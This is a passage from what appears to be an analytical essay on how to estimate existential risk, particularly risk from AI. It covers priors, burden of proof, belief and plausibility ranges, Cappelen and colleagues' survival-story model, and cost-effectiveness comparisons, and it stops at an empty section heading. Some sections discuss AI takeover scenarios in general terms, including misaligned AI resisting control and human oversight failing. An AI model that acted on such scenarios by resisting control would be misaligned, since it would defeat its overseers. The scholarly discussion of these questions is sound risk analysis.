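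Even in its narrower form, his argument overstates what refusing to name a number implies. Suppose a safety rule would cost $10 billion and cut the risk of a catastrophe by a tenth, and a government would pay $100 trillion to avoid that catastrophe for certain. The rule is worth its cost if the risk is above one in 1,000. A government that rejects the rule as too expensive, even without naming a number, is acting as though the risk is below one in 1,000, but not necessarily as though it is zero.

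Chappell is right that an unstated estimate can be worse than a stated one. But his argument supports every estimate above zero equally, so his criticism would not apply to a government that adopted Thorstad's estimate.

### Masrani and Mauricio

In *Probabilities Without Measurements*, Vaden Masrani rejects Ord's estimates on principle, drawing on the philosopher Karl Popper. Popper argued that nobody can predict the course of history, because it depends on discoveries that nobody can know about in advance. Masrani accepts conditional predictions, which state what will happen if something else happens first. He rules out unconditional ones, including probabilistic ones such as Ord's 10% estimate for AI, because he thinks forecasters can't assign probabilities to events that nobody has thought of. He says that relying on experts' credences doesn't help, because the choice of experts is arbitrary.

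If this argument works, it also rules out estimates of one in 600 and one in a million. But it may not work, because a forecaster can reserve some probability for "something nobody has thought of", as Ord did with his estimate for unforeseen hazards. Critics can fairly ask how he chose one in 30, but that is an objection to the size of the number.

In *Critical Rationalism and Bayesian Epistemology*, Masrani proposes a different way to make decisions, in which people suggest ideas, invite others to criticise them, and act on the idea that best survives the criticism. The more important the decision, the longer they should repeat this process before acting.

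Mauricio, a student of politics, economics and philosophy, replied in a guest post on Masrani's site. He agreed that hearing someone's arguments is often more useful than hearing their credences, but he didn't think this counted against Ord, since most of Ord's book is arguments and the numbers come near the end. Of all these replies, this one comes closest to defending the particular figures, because Mauricio points to Ord's evidence, but he doesn't show that the evidence leads to an estimate of one in ten.

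Mauricio also doubted that anyone can avoid using credences. For example, whether you pack an umbrella depends on how likely you think rain is, even if you never state a percentage. He therefore thought it better to make your credences as accurate as you can.

Mauricio's best argument concerns explanations that are probably false. When Masrani said that the best explanation is all we have, Mauricio replied that we also have the second-best and the third-best. Suppose a town's engineers think the noise from a dam is most likely harmless, but might come from a crack. If the town acts only on the best explanation, it does nothing. With even a rough probability for the crack, it can decide whether to pay for an inspection. Masrani could answer that "inspect the dam" is an idea that would survive criticism, but anyone criticizing that idea would presumably need some sense of how likely the crack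 was.

Mauricio granted that explicit probabilities can make guesswork look more authoritative than it is, and he recommended wide ranges as the remedy.

### Better methods and when to use them

Other researchers accept that estimates are necessary and argue about how to produce them. Tonn and Stiefel (2013) complained that researchers and commissions were calling the risk of human extinction high when none of their estimates were based on a rigorous method. Beard and colleagues (2020) reviewed 67 published claims about 13 kinds of hazard. About 45% of the sources, including every source on AI, relied at least partly on someone's subjective opinion, with no direct reference to a model or data.

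They informally rated ten methods on four criteria: how well a method uses the limited evidence (rigour), how well it handles what nobody knows (uncertainty), how easily a small research group can use it (accessibility), and how much it helps with policy and communication (utility).

| Method | Rigour | Uncertainty | Accessibility | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purely philosophical arguments | Very low | Very low | High | Very low |
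| Simple models and extrapolation | Low | Low | High | Low |
| Fault trees | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Bayesian networks | High/medium | High | Low | Medium |
| Adapting large scientific models | High | High | Very low | High |
| One person's judgement | Low/medium | Very low | High | Low |
| Opinion surveys | Medium | Low | Medium | Low |
| Surveys weighted by skill | Low/medium | Low | Low | Low |
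| Structured discussion among experts | High/medium | Medium | Low | Medium |
| Prediction markets | Medium | Low | Medium | Low |

Fault trees and Bayesian networks both break a disaster into the events that could lead to it, but Bayesian networks work better when those events affect each other. The estimates in Ord's table are mostly one person's judgement. Beard and colleagues thought that even this method could be much improved. A few hours of training can teach most people to judge how uncertain they are, but few people who published estimates had reported any such training.

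They particularly wanted more structured discussion among experts, and described an unpublished study by the researcher David Manheim. When he asked infectious disease specialists about a natural disease that kills a billion people, they tended to dispute that this could ever happen. He then asked them for a fundamental reason why it was impossible, and to imagine what such a disease would have to be like. After that, they gave useful answers that agreed reasonably well. One still thought it impossible, but now argued that public health measures would always stop the disease in time. The questioning produced reasons that others could examine, but it may also have pushed the estimates up, since Manheim was arguing with the experts while he questioned them.

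Seth Baum of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute (GCRI), a think tank, replied to the review in a paper that he summarises in GCRI's *Quantifying the Probability of Existential Catastrophe*. He noticed that the methods with the best results were generally the hardest to use. The table mostly supports this, although weighted surveys are hard to use and give poor results.

Baum also separated the chance that a disaster occurs from the chance that it is severe enough to count as existential:

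P(existential catastrophe) = P(disaster) × P(severe enough, given the disaster)

For example, if nuclear war had a 10% chance this century, and one such war in 100 would permanently ruin humanity's prospects, the existential risk from nuclear war would be one in 1,000. Researchers can study the first factor through past crises and near misses. The second depends on how well survivors would cope, and studying that requires different expertise.

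The two sides differed most over when anyone needs a probability. Beard and colleagues held that researchers must quantify risks to decide which to work on, and to judge measures that reduce one risk but increase another. Baum thought a number arguably matters only when it affects a decision. In his view, people should take an action that reduces a risk and has no downside, however large or small the risk is. He added that decision-makers often learn more from the analysis than from the resulting number.

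The size of a risk estimate matters when it changes a decision. The $10 billion safety rule is worth its cost at any risk above one in 1,000, so it passes whether the government accepts Ord's estimate of one in six or Thorstad's of one in 600. If the rule cost $100 billion, the threshold would be one in 100, and the rule would be worth its cost only on Ord's estimate.

In *Existential Risk Assessment* (2020), Beard, Rowe and Fox accepted that rigorous methods tend to be harder to use. They maintained that researchers could still easily improve both rigor and usability, and that whether a claim about probability is appropriate depends on its context.

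### Alternatives to a single number

One proposal from 2026 is to find ways to turn subjective probabilities into figures that institutions will accept. Investors already do something similar. They can't watch a company go bankrupt hundreds of times to measure how often it fails, so they study its situation and guess how likely it is to fail. Their guesses affect its share price, and other people act on that price without asking for a frequency.

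Share prices work partly because investors lose money when they guess badly. Nobody can collect on a bet that humanity will die out, and Metaculus had to ask users to answer its question on human extinction in good faith. Beard and colleagues suggest markets on near misses, such as whether a terrorist group will detonate a nuclear weapon. Those could pay out, though someone would still have to judge how often a near miss becomes a catastrophe. A critic of the 2026 proposal doubted that the lack of an official figure was the real obstacle, arguing that people see nuclear war as less of a threat than they once did mostly because the topic is less prominent.

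Andrew Lohn's *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (2026), a brief for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, recommends asking experts for more than a probability. ("P(doom)" is slang for a person's estimate of the probability of an AI catastrophe.) Lohn distinguishes randomness, such as not knowing how a die will land, from ignorance, such as not knowing what is on its faces. He thinks ignorance is the main problem in assessing AI risk.

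His example is a six-sided die of which you have seen only three faces. One has a star and two are blank. He gives three answers to the question of whether a star will come up:

- **Belief** is the share of the faces that you know have a star, which is 1/6.
- **Plausibility** is the share that could have a star. That includes the three hidden faces, so it is 4/6.
- **Probability**, if you assume that the hidden faces resemble the visible ones, is 1/3.

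The range from 1/6 to 4/6 shows how much you don't know, and the single figure of 1/3 hides it. The difference becomes clear if you look at more faces, or at another die:

| What you have seen | Belief | Probability | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| One star, two blanks, three faces hidden | 1/6 | 1/3 | 4/6 |
| One star, three blanks, two faces hidden | 1/6 | 1/4 | 3/6 |
| Two stars, four blanks, none hidden | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |

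The first and last dice have the same probability, but further inspection could change your mind only about the first. Alexander would say that you can always ask how much evidence a number is based on. Lohn wants experts to report the amount of evidence routinely.

Your prior determines where in the range your estimate falls. If you assumed each hidden face was equally likely to have a star or be blank, the probability for the first die would be 5/12. If you knew that the manufacturer rarely used stars, it would be closer to 1/6. You can't tell from the visible faces which assumption is right. Ord and Thorstad are in a similar position when they disagree about priors.

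To apply this to AI, Lohn divides an expert's confidence into three parts that add up to 1: certainty that catastrophe will happen, certainty that it won't, and ignorance. He ignores the third part when he calculates a probability:

probability = certainty of catastrophe ÷ (certainty of catastrophe + certainty of no catastrophe)

Lohn uses this to reinterpret a study in which a worried group put the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 at 25% and a sceptical group put it at 0.1%. Both groups could have the same certainty of catastrophe, 0.0005. The formula gives 0.1% for the sceptics if their certainty that there will be no catastrophe is 0.4995, and 25% for the worried group if theirs is only 0.0015 and they count nearly everything else as ignorance. The two groups would then agree about the evidence for catastrophe and disagree about the evidence against it. Lohn doesn't claim they thought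 this, and he infers from their stated reasons that their levels of belief probably differed too.

A critic who says there is little positive evidence for an AI catastrophe is arguing for low belief, while a defender who says nobody has ruled one out is arguing for high plausibility. Both can be right, but neither claim is enough to establish a probability of one in ten.

Lohn concedes that belief and plausibility are also attempts to quantify something unknowable, and that they are not always lower and upper limits on the probability. The results can depend heavily on how an analyst interprets and combines experts' judgments. Suppose two independent experts are 15% and 20% certain of catastrophe. If the analyst treats the remaining 85% and 80% as ignorance, the combined belief is 32% and the plausibility is 100%. If the analyst treats them as confidence that there will be no catastrophe,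 one standard rule gives 4.2% for both belief and plausibility. Another rule, which counts the experts' disagreement as ignorance, gives a belief of 3% and a plausibility of 32%.

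## Who bears the burden of proof

Nobody can describe every way the coming century could go, so anyone who estimates existential risk has to assume something about the possibilities they leave out. A critic may assume humanity is safe until someone shows otherwise, and a defender of the estimates may reply that safety needs an argument too. Because the evidence is thin, the starting assumption has a large effect on the final figure.

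### Extraordinary claims

Thorstad puts the burden of proof on people who publish high estimates. In *Epistemics* (October 2023), he says they must do more than show that a catastrophe is physically possible, that our evidence doesn't rule it out, or that a few considerations point towards it. Extraordinary claims are unlikely to begin with, so only extraordinary evidence can make them probable.

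Neither of Thorstad's two detailed examples is a risk figure. In the first, the economist Robin Hanson considered four explanations for the most striking UFO sightings: mistakes, hoaxes, secret groups on Earth and secret groups from elsewhere. Thorstad complains that Hanson dismissed mistakes, the usual explanation, in a few sentences and gave no real argument for taking UFOs more seriously than ghosts. The second is a claim by Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, that the Bank of Japan's tight monetary policy had cost the country trillions of dollars. Yudkowsky pointed out that the economy grew after the bank loosened its policy in 2013. A critic who checked the official data found no clear change in the trend, and even the economics blogger Yudkowsky had relied on thought "trillions" seemed excessive.

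In both examples we have a good reason to doubt the claim before looking at the details. People often misjudge what they see in the sky, and central bankers usually know more about monetary policy than amateurs do. Thorstad needs a similar reason to doubt that new technology is very dangerous. The long survival of other species is one, but Ord denies that we can learn much from it about dangers that humans create.

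Yudkowsky rejects the version of the principle he found in the software developer Hal Finney's writing, which says that people need strong justification to depart from the majority view. Thorstad sometimes comes close to this view, as when he says that most observers regard high estimates of existential risk as extraordinary. But if the majority decided which claims were extraordinary, the burden of proof would shift whenever public opinion did, even if nobody had learned anything new about the risk. Thorstad's principle is more defensible as a statement about priors.

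### Low probability as the default

In December 2025, Thorstad gave a more general reason for starting with a low probability. He invented the "time of carols", a future in which people are kept bound and forced to listen to Christmas songs forever. Nobody has disproved it, but he would happily give it a probability below 10<sup>−100</sup>. Anyone can make up countless detailed claims about the far future, and most of them exclude each other. The probabilities of competing claims can't add up to more than 1, so at most 100 of them can have a 1% chance each. Thorstad concludes that such a claim should get a very low probability unless someone argues for a higher one.

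He aims this mainly at the time of perils hypothesis. In its ambitious versions, the risk is 10 or 20% this century, starts to fall steeply within a few centuries, drops by a factor of 10,000 or more, and then stays low without exception for at least a million years. Each added detail can only make the hypothesis less likely. If each of these four claims had a 20% chance given the ones before it, the chance that all four are true would be about one in 600.

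The argument is much weaker against the claim that an existential catastrophe will happen this century, because many different futures would make that claim true. Suppose there are 600 equally likely futures. If 100 of them end in catastrophe, the risk is Ord's one in six, and if only one does, it is Thorstad's one in 600. Each future is equally improbable on both views, so we can't use the rule that detailed claims deserve low probabilities to decide which view is right.

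The rule does constrain anyone who supports a high figure with a single detailed story. Carlsmith, for example, has to multiply six probabilities, and adding detail to his scenario can't make it more likely.

### How the prior changes the answer

To see how much the starting point matters, it helps to write probabilities as odds, meaning the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a credence, then takes a simple form:

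new odds = likelihood ratio × old odds

Suppose someone initially gives catastrophe a probability of 1 in 100, or odds of 1 to 99. They then find evidence that is 11 times as probable if a catastrophe is coming as if it isn't. This raises the odds to 11 to 99, or 1 to 9, which is a probability of 10%. If they had started at 1 in 10,000, the same evidence would have raised the probability to only about 0.11%.

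Stronger evidence raises both estimates but can still leave them far apart:

| Prior | After a likelihood ratio of 11 | After 100 | After 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 10% | 50% | 91% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.1% | 9% | 50% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.11% | 1% | 9% |

Two people can therefore agree completely about the strength of the evidence, calculate correctly, and still reach estimates that differ by a factor of about 90. To settle the disagreement, they will have to argue about the prior or find much more evidence.

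Three independent pieces of evidence, each with a likelihood ratio of 11, have a combined ratio of 1,331, enough to move the person who started at one in 10,000 to about 12%. But if all three come from people who have read the same book, together they may be only slightly stronger evidence than one of them alone.

Thorstad's principle follows from this arithmetic, but nothing in the arithmetic determines how low the prior should be.

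### Whose prior is the default?

Chappell objects that Thorstad treats his own prior as the correct one until somebody defeats it. Reasonable people disagree about which claims are implausible before hearing any argument, and Chappell finds some of Thorstad's assumptions very implausible. For instance, he thinks Thorstad assumes that humans could not possibly settle other star systems in the next two thousand years. Chappell can't imagine being so confident about technology's limits even a few centuries ahead. If Thorstad may demand extensive argument from anyone who disagrees with him, Chappell could demand the same from Thorstad. He calls the one-sided demand "stacking the deck" and suggests that whoever wants to change another person's mind should offer them an argument.

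On this last point, Thorstad's practice is closer to Chappell's advice than the dispute suggests. Thorstad says he leaves his own probabilities out of his academic papers because he hasn't given readers adequate grounds for them. He prefers to say how weak the arguments are and let readers draw their own conclusions. He also reports that nearly all his academic readers are less confident than he is in many of the claims he criticises. That explains why he feels little need to argue for a low prior to them, but it doesn't show that their prior is right.

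Chappell's reply defeats one version of the inflation charge, in which the critic asserts without argument that a reasonable prior is very low and leaves others to rebut it. By the same reasoning, Ord can't simply assert that the prior is high. Chappell was mostly defending the time of perils hypothesis, and he said he had nothing distinctive to add on how probable it is. His objection leaves the critic's second premise unproven, but he doesn't show that it is false.

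Nick Beckstead, another philosopher who defends longtermism, holds that confidence in either direction is unwarranted. This sounds neutral, but it can have a large effect on the estimate. Suppose someone gives 90% weight to a view on which the risk is one in 10,000, and 10% weight to Ord's view:

(0.9 × 1/10,000) + (0.1 × 1/6) ≈ 1/60

The result is ten times lower than Ord's figure and ten times higher than Thorstad's. A little doubt about the low estimate raises the average a lot, while the same doubt about Ord's would barely lower it. Thorstad could reply that we are often right to be confident, and that nobody should give the time of carols a 10% weight out of humility. So Beckstead's advice is useful only if we already have some reason to take the high estimate seriously, and Thorstad denies that we do.

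### What makes a forecast too wild?

In *Forecasting transformative AI* (2021), Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, accepted that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence but tried to show that one important claim is less extraordinary than it sounds. By "transformative AI" he meant AI powerful enough to bring about a radically different future, in particular AI that can do nearly everything people do to advance science and technology. He estimated a more than 10% chance that it would arrive by 2036, about a 50% chance by 2060 and about a two in three chance by 2100.

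Karnofsky at first found such forecasts too wild to believe. He thinks a reaction like this usually comes from a simple comparison that makes the claim look unlikely. When a founder says her company will be the next Google, we think of the huge number of start-ups that failed. That comparison gives us a prior, and we can then ask what makes her company different. He therefore looked for comparisons that might justify his reaction to the AI forecasts, and examined each one.

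Karnofsky gave a 15 to 30% chance that ours is the most important century of all. The chance for a century picked at random is much lower. Humans have existed for 500 to 50,000 centuries, depending on who counts as human, so if our future is as long as our past, the chance is between one in 1,000 and one in 100,000. If civilisation lasts for billions of years, it is below one in ten million.

Karnofsky answered that ours is not a century picked at random. If humanity has billions of years ahead, we are among the very first people, and early centuries have more opportunity to affect everything that follows. He suggested a 10% chance that our descendants will launch a stable civilisation across the galaxy within the next 100 centuries. Spread evenly, that gives each century a chance of about one in 1,000. To raise that to his estimate of 15 to 30%, he would need evidence with a likelihood ratio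 of about 180 to 430. He admitted that a burden of proof remained. He could also point to the economy, which has grown more in the last two centuries than in all earlier history.

A sceptic might also say that people have been trying to build such AI for decades and have always failed. A report for Open Philanthropy on "semi-informative priors" estimated the chance of success from the viewpoint of someone who knows almost nothing about AI, but learns each year how long people have been trying, how much they have spent, and that they have not yet succeeded. It counted from 1956, when researchers held the conference usually taken as the beginning of the field. Its best guess for the probability of AI that matches human abilities in general was 8% by 2036, 13% by 2060 and 20% by 2100, with a range of 5 to 35% for 2100.

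The reasoning resembles an old puzzle about how likely the sun is to rise tomorrow if all you know is that it has risen every day so far. A classic answer starts by treating every possible daily chance of sunrise as equally likely, then updates on the record. Applied to 65 years of failure at AI, the same rule gives a 79/145 chance, or about 54%, of success in the following 79 years. But the rule would give the same answer for a time machine that people had been trying to build since 1956. Although a short record of failure is only weak evidence that something is impossible, it is no evidence that it is possible. The paper's lower figure of 20% therefore depends partly on a judgement about how hard such problems tend to be.

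Another comparison is with economic growth. The world economy has grown by a few per cent a year for about two centuries, whereas transformative AI might double it every year. Karnofsky replied that growth had accelerated over most of the longer historical record. One model that extrapolates this acceleration predicts explosive growth between 2043 and 2065, but he warned readers not to rely on it heavily because it fits the suddenness of the industrial revolution poorly. He thought the growth comparison was a good reason to doubt forecasts of transformative AI by 2036, but a weaker reason to doubt forecasts of it by 2100.

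Karnofsky cited a review of old forecasts that found only one period of excessive optimism about human-level AI, roughly from 1956 to 1973, though many people assume there were several. The enthusiasm of the early 1980s was mainly about narrow commercial software.

Karnofsky also distrusted very general reasons for disbelief, such as the rule that anyone who calls their own cause hugely important must be wrong. He argued that some people will presumably live in the most important century, and that a rule that would reliably lead them to deny it is dangerous. A sceptic can reply that if there are 1,000 centuries, people who follow the rule will be right in 999 of them. Karnofsky's point is still a good reason to let specific evidence override the rule.

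Karnofsky answers part of the inflation charge directly by giving reasons for a higher prior instead of only asking for one. But he claims that transformative AI may arrive, and that humans may then stop being the main force in world events. He lists misaligned AI as one way this could happen, alongside others that might be good. To get from his two in three to Ord's one in ten, one must assume about a 15% chance that transformative AI would cause an existential catastrophe. Starting from the report's 20%, one must assume a 50% chance.

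The sceptic also has to estimate the chance of catastrophe if such AI arrives by 2100. Someone who accepts the report's 20% chance of arrival but wants to keep the total risk at one in 600 must put the chance of catastrophe given arrival at no more than one in 120.

### Asking optimists how humanity survives

In *AI Survival Stories* (2025), the philosophers Herman Cappelen, Simon Goldstein and John Hawthorne tried to move the burden of proof onto optimists. Authors such as Carlsmith usually list the steps to catastrophe and defend each one, so a critic can reject the story as speculative without offering another. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne instead begin with a short argument from two premises: AI will become extremely powerful, and if it does, it will destroy humanity. If humanity survives, at least one premise is false, and they ask optimists which one and why.

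They describe four main routes to survival and an obstacle to each:

- In a technical plateau, the science is too hard for anyone to build AI that could threaten humanity. The obstacle is how fast AI has improved, given the money and talent going into it.
- In a cultural plateau, humanity bans the research. The obstacle is that each country or company gains by continuing while the others stop, and the ban must hold for thousands of years.
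- In alignment, powerful AI systems have goals that don't lead them to destroy us. The obstacle is that they may compete with us for resources, or resist our attempts to control them.
- In oversight, people reliably detect and disable the dangerous systems. The obstacle is that fallible people and tools would have to work almost perfectly for a very long time.

Cappelen and colleagues compare the routes to four coins. If the first lands heads, humanity survives. If it lands tails, humanity tosses the second, and so on, until a fourth tail means destruction. The probability of destruction is therefore the chance that the first route fails, times the chance that the second fails given that the first has, and so on through all four. They worked it out for several imaginary people:

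| Outlook | Technical plateau works | Cultural plateau works | Alignment works | Oversight works | Humanity is destroyed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong optimist | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0.01% |
| Moderate optimist | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 6.25% |
| Favours alignment | 10% | 20% | 50% | 40% | 21.6% |
| Favours a ban | 5% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 47.9% |
| Pessimist | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 65.6% |

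The pessimist's estimate is 6,561 times the strong optimist's, even though they differ by only a factor of nine about each route. A person who gives each route somewhere between 5 and 25% gets a range of about 32 to 81%. (The authors print 24% for the lower end, but 0.75 multiplied by itself four times is about 32%.)

They think that the strong optimist is unreasonable and that the risk is at least about 5%. In one of their examples, someone thinks there is an 80% chance that one of the two plateaus will happen, which leaves a 20% chance of extremely powerful AI. To keep the risk of destruction at or below 5%, that person must be at least 75% confident that alignment or oversight will work.

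An optimist can reach a much lower figure while being less confident than the strong optimist. Someone who gives each route an 80% chance arrives at one in 625, close to Thorstad's estimate. But each percentage is conditional on the earlier routes failing, so 80% is harder to defend for the later ones. By the time oversight matters, scientists have built extremely powerful AI, no ban has stopped them, and the systems have goals that would lead them to destroy humanity. An optimist who is 80% confident that people would still detect and disable all such systems owes some explanation of how.

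Cappelen and colleagues also look at a few thousand years, while Ord and Thorstad look at one century. A constant risk of one in 600 per century adds up to about 5% over 3,000 years, so a reader could accept the paper's main conclusion and still agree with Thorstad about the next hundred years. Someone who expects powerful AI soon would put more of the risk in this century, but even if all 5% fell then, it would be only half of Ord's figure for AI.

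Rory Svarc (2025), in *Defending Alignment*, objected that Cappelen and colleagues had not substantiated their claim that powerful AI would enter into destructive conflict with people, since countries often have conflicting goals without destroying each other. Cappelen and colleagues replied that countries deter one another because they are similarly strong, while humanity might be unable to deter a vastly more powerful AI. They added that they had never set out to prove that alignment would fail, and only needed their arguments to lower the probability that it would succeed. This is a fair defence of the paper, but it shows how much the burden of proof depends on the claim. Someone who only wants to establish a risk of 5% can leave much more unproven than someone who wants to establish a risk of 50%.

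### Listing steps or listing routes

The two ways of making the estimate are logically close. In the preprint of their paper, Cappelen and colleagues note that denying any premise in an earlier step-by-step argument by the philosopher Leonard Dung produces a survival story. Likewise, if any one of Carlsmith's premises is false, humanity avoids the catastrophe he describes. If the premises and survival stories match one for one, both methods give the same estimate.

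In practice, people leave things off their lists, and the omissions push the two estimates in opposite directions. Imagine an analyst who can describe one route to an AI catastrophe, which she gives 3%, and several routes to survival, which she gives 80% in total. The remaining 17% covers futures she can't describe. With the same beliefs, she reports a risk of 3% if she lists the steps to catastrophe and counts everything else as survival, but 20% if she lists the routes to survival and counts everything else as catastrophe.

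In *Estimating the probability of AI existential catastrophe*, Dung (2025) replies to Cappelen and colleagues that listing steps gives a lower bound on the risk, listing survival routes gives an upper bound, and researchers should use both. On this approach, the analyst would report a range of 3 to 20%. To narrow it, she would need a reason to think that the undescribed futures are mostly safe or mostly dangerous, and a rule about who bears the burden of proof doesn't provide one.

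Dung also named a route that Cappelen and colleagues had partly neglected but were happy to add, in which there are many superhumanly intelligent systems and the well-behaved ones restrain the others. If this route had a 50% chance of working after the other four had failed, the moderate optimist's estimate would fall from 6.25% to about 3.1%.

They also agreed in principle that their method gives an upper bound, but doubted that it overestimates the risk by much. They compared it to guessing whether a friend will come to a party. You list the reasons he might stay away, such as illness, a better party or a babysitter who cancels. You may have missed a reason, but probably not an important one. But we have all seen many people miss parties, and nobody has seen a civilisation live through the arrival of superhuman AI, so we have much less reason to trust a list of the ways it could go well.

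An upper bound also depends on the numbers used to calculate it. The philosopher Kate Vredenburgh worried that some of the routes might not keep humanity safe. Even if AI stopped improving, society might build so much of it into banks, armies and governments that a shock in one place could bring down the rest, much as a financial crisis spreads between banks. Cappelen and colleagues answered that AI that could destroy humanity slowly would count as extremely powerful, so their definition of a technical plateau excludes this case. That keeps the model consistent, but anyone who uses the definition should give a technical plateau a lower probability.

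Another difficulty is that one route's failure may be evidence that the others will fail too. Marco Grossi (2025), in *What are the odds?*, argued that if we have no reason to favour success or failure, the structure of the model makes the risk higher than it first seems. Four fair coins all land tails one time in 16, which is the moderate optimist's 6.25%. But if the coins share the same unknown bias, and every bias is equally likely, the chance of four tails rises to one in five, because each tail is evidence that the coins favour tails. Similarly, if governments failed to agree on a ban because companies were racing each other, the same race might leave too little time for alignment and oversight.

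### Believing in a risk and proving safety

People can mean two things when they say that AI developers bear the burden of proof. They may mean that anyone who claims the risk is low should justify that belief, or that nobody should carry out a dangerous activity until they have shown it is safe enough. Someone can accept the rule about activities without believing that the risk is high.

Suppose a company has given a new drug to 100 patients without harming any of them. The law allows the company to sell the drug only if it can show that fewer than one patient in 10,000 will suffer serious harm. The trial can't show this, because even if the true rate were 3%, there would be almost a 5% chance of seeing no harm in 100 patients. The regulator should therefore refuse permission, even if she knows that similar drugs seriously harm about one patient in 20,000 and estimates the same rate for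 this one. Her refusal would be consistent with that estimate, so it would be a mistake to cite the refusal as evidence that the drug harms 3% of patients.

The same mistake is possible with AI. A defender of high estimates may reasonably say that no company has shown its future systems to be safe. If that is a reason to make companies wait, it is equally good whether the risk is one in ten or one in 600, as long as both are above what the public should accept. It can't support the higher estimate over the lower one, so it is an indirect reply to the inflation charge.

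The rule about activities is also harder to apply than it sounds. Vredenburgh points out that whether an activity passes can depend on how many choices we judge together. Suppose the highest acceptable risk is one in 10,000, and each new AI system adds a risk of one in 100,000. Every system passes when judged separately, but 1,000 of them together carry a risk of about 1%. Opponents of regulation can also invoke the rule. Narayanan and Kapoor think restricting AI would probably increase existential risk. If they are right, the rule would require a government to show that its restrictions are safe.

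Missing proof of safety can support a higher risk estimate when developers have seriously tried to show that a system is safe and failed. Suppose their method succeeds for 90% of safe systems and wrongly clears 30% of dangerous ones. Failure is then seven times as likely for a dangerous system (70%) as for a safe one (10%). A failure should raise a 1% credence that the system is dangerous to about 6.6%, and a 0.01% credence to about 0.07%. If nobody has tried, or if the method would fail for every system, the likelihood ratio is 1 and neither credence should change.

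## Precaution for the sake of people alive now

Defenders of the high estimates can also answer the inflation charge indirectly, by arguing that a much lower figure would be bad enough. About 8.2 billion people are alive today. If there is a 1% chance that all of them will die this century, the expected number of deaths is 82 million. At Thorstad's figure of one in 600, it is still nearly 14 million. Anyone who cares about those people has a reason to pay for precautions, whatever they think about future generations.

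Thorstad agrees with part of this argument. He wrote in an online reply to Grilo that even a 1% chance of literal extinction this century "should be life-alteringly frightening on many moral views (including mine!)". He concluded that most plausible ways of resisting the focus on existential risk must include an argument that the risk is a fair bit lower than 1%. If a critic showed that Ord's figure was inflated tenfold, the corrected figure would be one in 60, and people would still have good reason to be alarmed.

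In *"Long-Termism" vs. "Existential Risk"*, Alexander (2022) thought concern for present people was the better way to introduce existential risk to the public. He would tell anyone under about 50 that unaligned AI might kill them and everyone they know, an argument that requires no view about what we owe to people in the year 30,000.

### Uncertainty and safety

In *Existential risk, AI, and the inevitable turn in human history*, the economist Tyler Cowen (2023) argues that such warnings should not move us, because AI's effects are as hard to predict as those of the printing press and fossil fuels, which nobody foresaw. He recommends "radical agnosticism", which treats extinction, like every other specific scenario, as a distant possibility. He also suspects that people argue themselves into pessimism, because it is easier to describe how everything could be destroyed than how a transformed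 world would work.

Alexander (2023), in *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, accused Cowen of reasoning that because nobody has any idea what will happen, everything will be fine. ("MR" is Marginal Revolution, the blog where Cowen's post appeared.) If astronomers saw an alien starship 100 miles long approaching Earth, nobody could predict what it would do, but that would not be a good reason to relax.

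Alexander wasn't sure what Cowen's argument was, so he answered three versions of it. The first, which is close to Thorstad's charge, is that hardly anything threatens to kill all of humanity, so we should keep our estimate very low until someone gives us strong evidence for a higher one. Alexander replied that the low starting point depends on which comparison we choose. Of about a hundred major inventions since the beginning of agriculture, none has killed us all. But by his count, more intelligent human species have replaced their predecessors about a dozen times, and the predecessors died out each time. He said Cowen had given no argument for the first comparison, but he didn't claim that the second was the right one.

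The second version counts possibilities, which needn't be equally likely or equally specific. On this version, if extinction is one of 100 things that could happen, perhaps it has a 1% chance. Someone could make the starship seem safer in the same way, by thinking of more harmless reasons for its visit.

The third version is that we should give a danger no weight until someone proves it is real. Alexander compared this to doctors saying early in the COVID-19 pandemic, before anyone had studied the question, that there was no evidence the virus could spread between people.

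The starship analogy is a good answer to anyone who takes ignorance of a danger as a sign of safety. But it doesn't support Alexander's own estimate of a 33% chance that AI will cause human extinction, because most people would worry about the starship even if they thought it only 1% likely to be hostile.

Alexander also says little about the rest of Cowen's case. Cowen argues that the stability most Americans have known is ending anyway, so stopping AI wouldn't preserve it, and that stopping would mean giving up immense benefits. But this argument also depends on a forecast. Cowen expects AI to do considerably more good than harm, which is hard to reconcile with his claim that nobody can predict even the medium-term effects of such a technology.

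### The cost of saving a life

Worrying about a risk doesn't tell us how much to spend on it. As an illustration, with invented figures, suppose a $10 billion programme would remove a tenth of the risk that all 8.2 billion people die:

cost per expected life saved = $10 billion ÷ (8.2 billion × risk × 1/10)

| Risk without the programme | Expected lives saved | Cost per expected life saved |
|---|---|---|
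| 10% | 82 million | $122 |
| 1% | 8.2 million | $1,220 |
| 1 in 600 | 1.4 million | $7,300 |
| 0.1% | 820,000 | $12,200 |
| 0.001% | 8,200 | $1.2 million |

A donor could give the money to a health charity instead. According to *Our Top Charities*, a list by the charity evaluator GiveWell, the mosquito nets it funded through the Against Malaria Foundation in 2022–2024 cost an average of $5,500 per life saved. The programme saves about 45 times as many lives per dollar as the nets if the risk is 10%, but less than half as many if the risk is 0.1%. The two are equal at a risk of about one in 450, so on Thorstad's estimate of one in 600, the nets save slightly more lives per dollar.

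Governments of rich countries will pay much more. They use the "value of a statistical life", which is based on what people will pay for small reductions in their own risk of death. If 10,000 people would each pay $1,420 to avoid a one in 10,000 chance of dying, together they would pay $14.2 million to prevent one expected death. The US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) currently gives this figure for analyses with a base year of 2025.

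By this standard, the programme is worth funding even at a risk of 0.001%, when it costs $1.2 million per life saved. But at that risk, a donor could save more than 200 times as many people with the same money by buying mosquito nets instead. A government may therefore have good reason to fund the programme at any of the risks in the table, while a donor's choice depends heavily on which estimate is right.

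That result for governments assumes that the United States values foreign lives as highly as American ones. If it counted only its own population of about 330 million, and the risk were 0.001%, the programme would save an expected 330 lives at a cost of about $30 million each, and would fail the test.

### Shulman and Thornley's calculation

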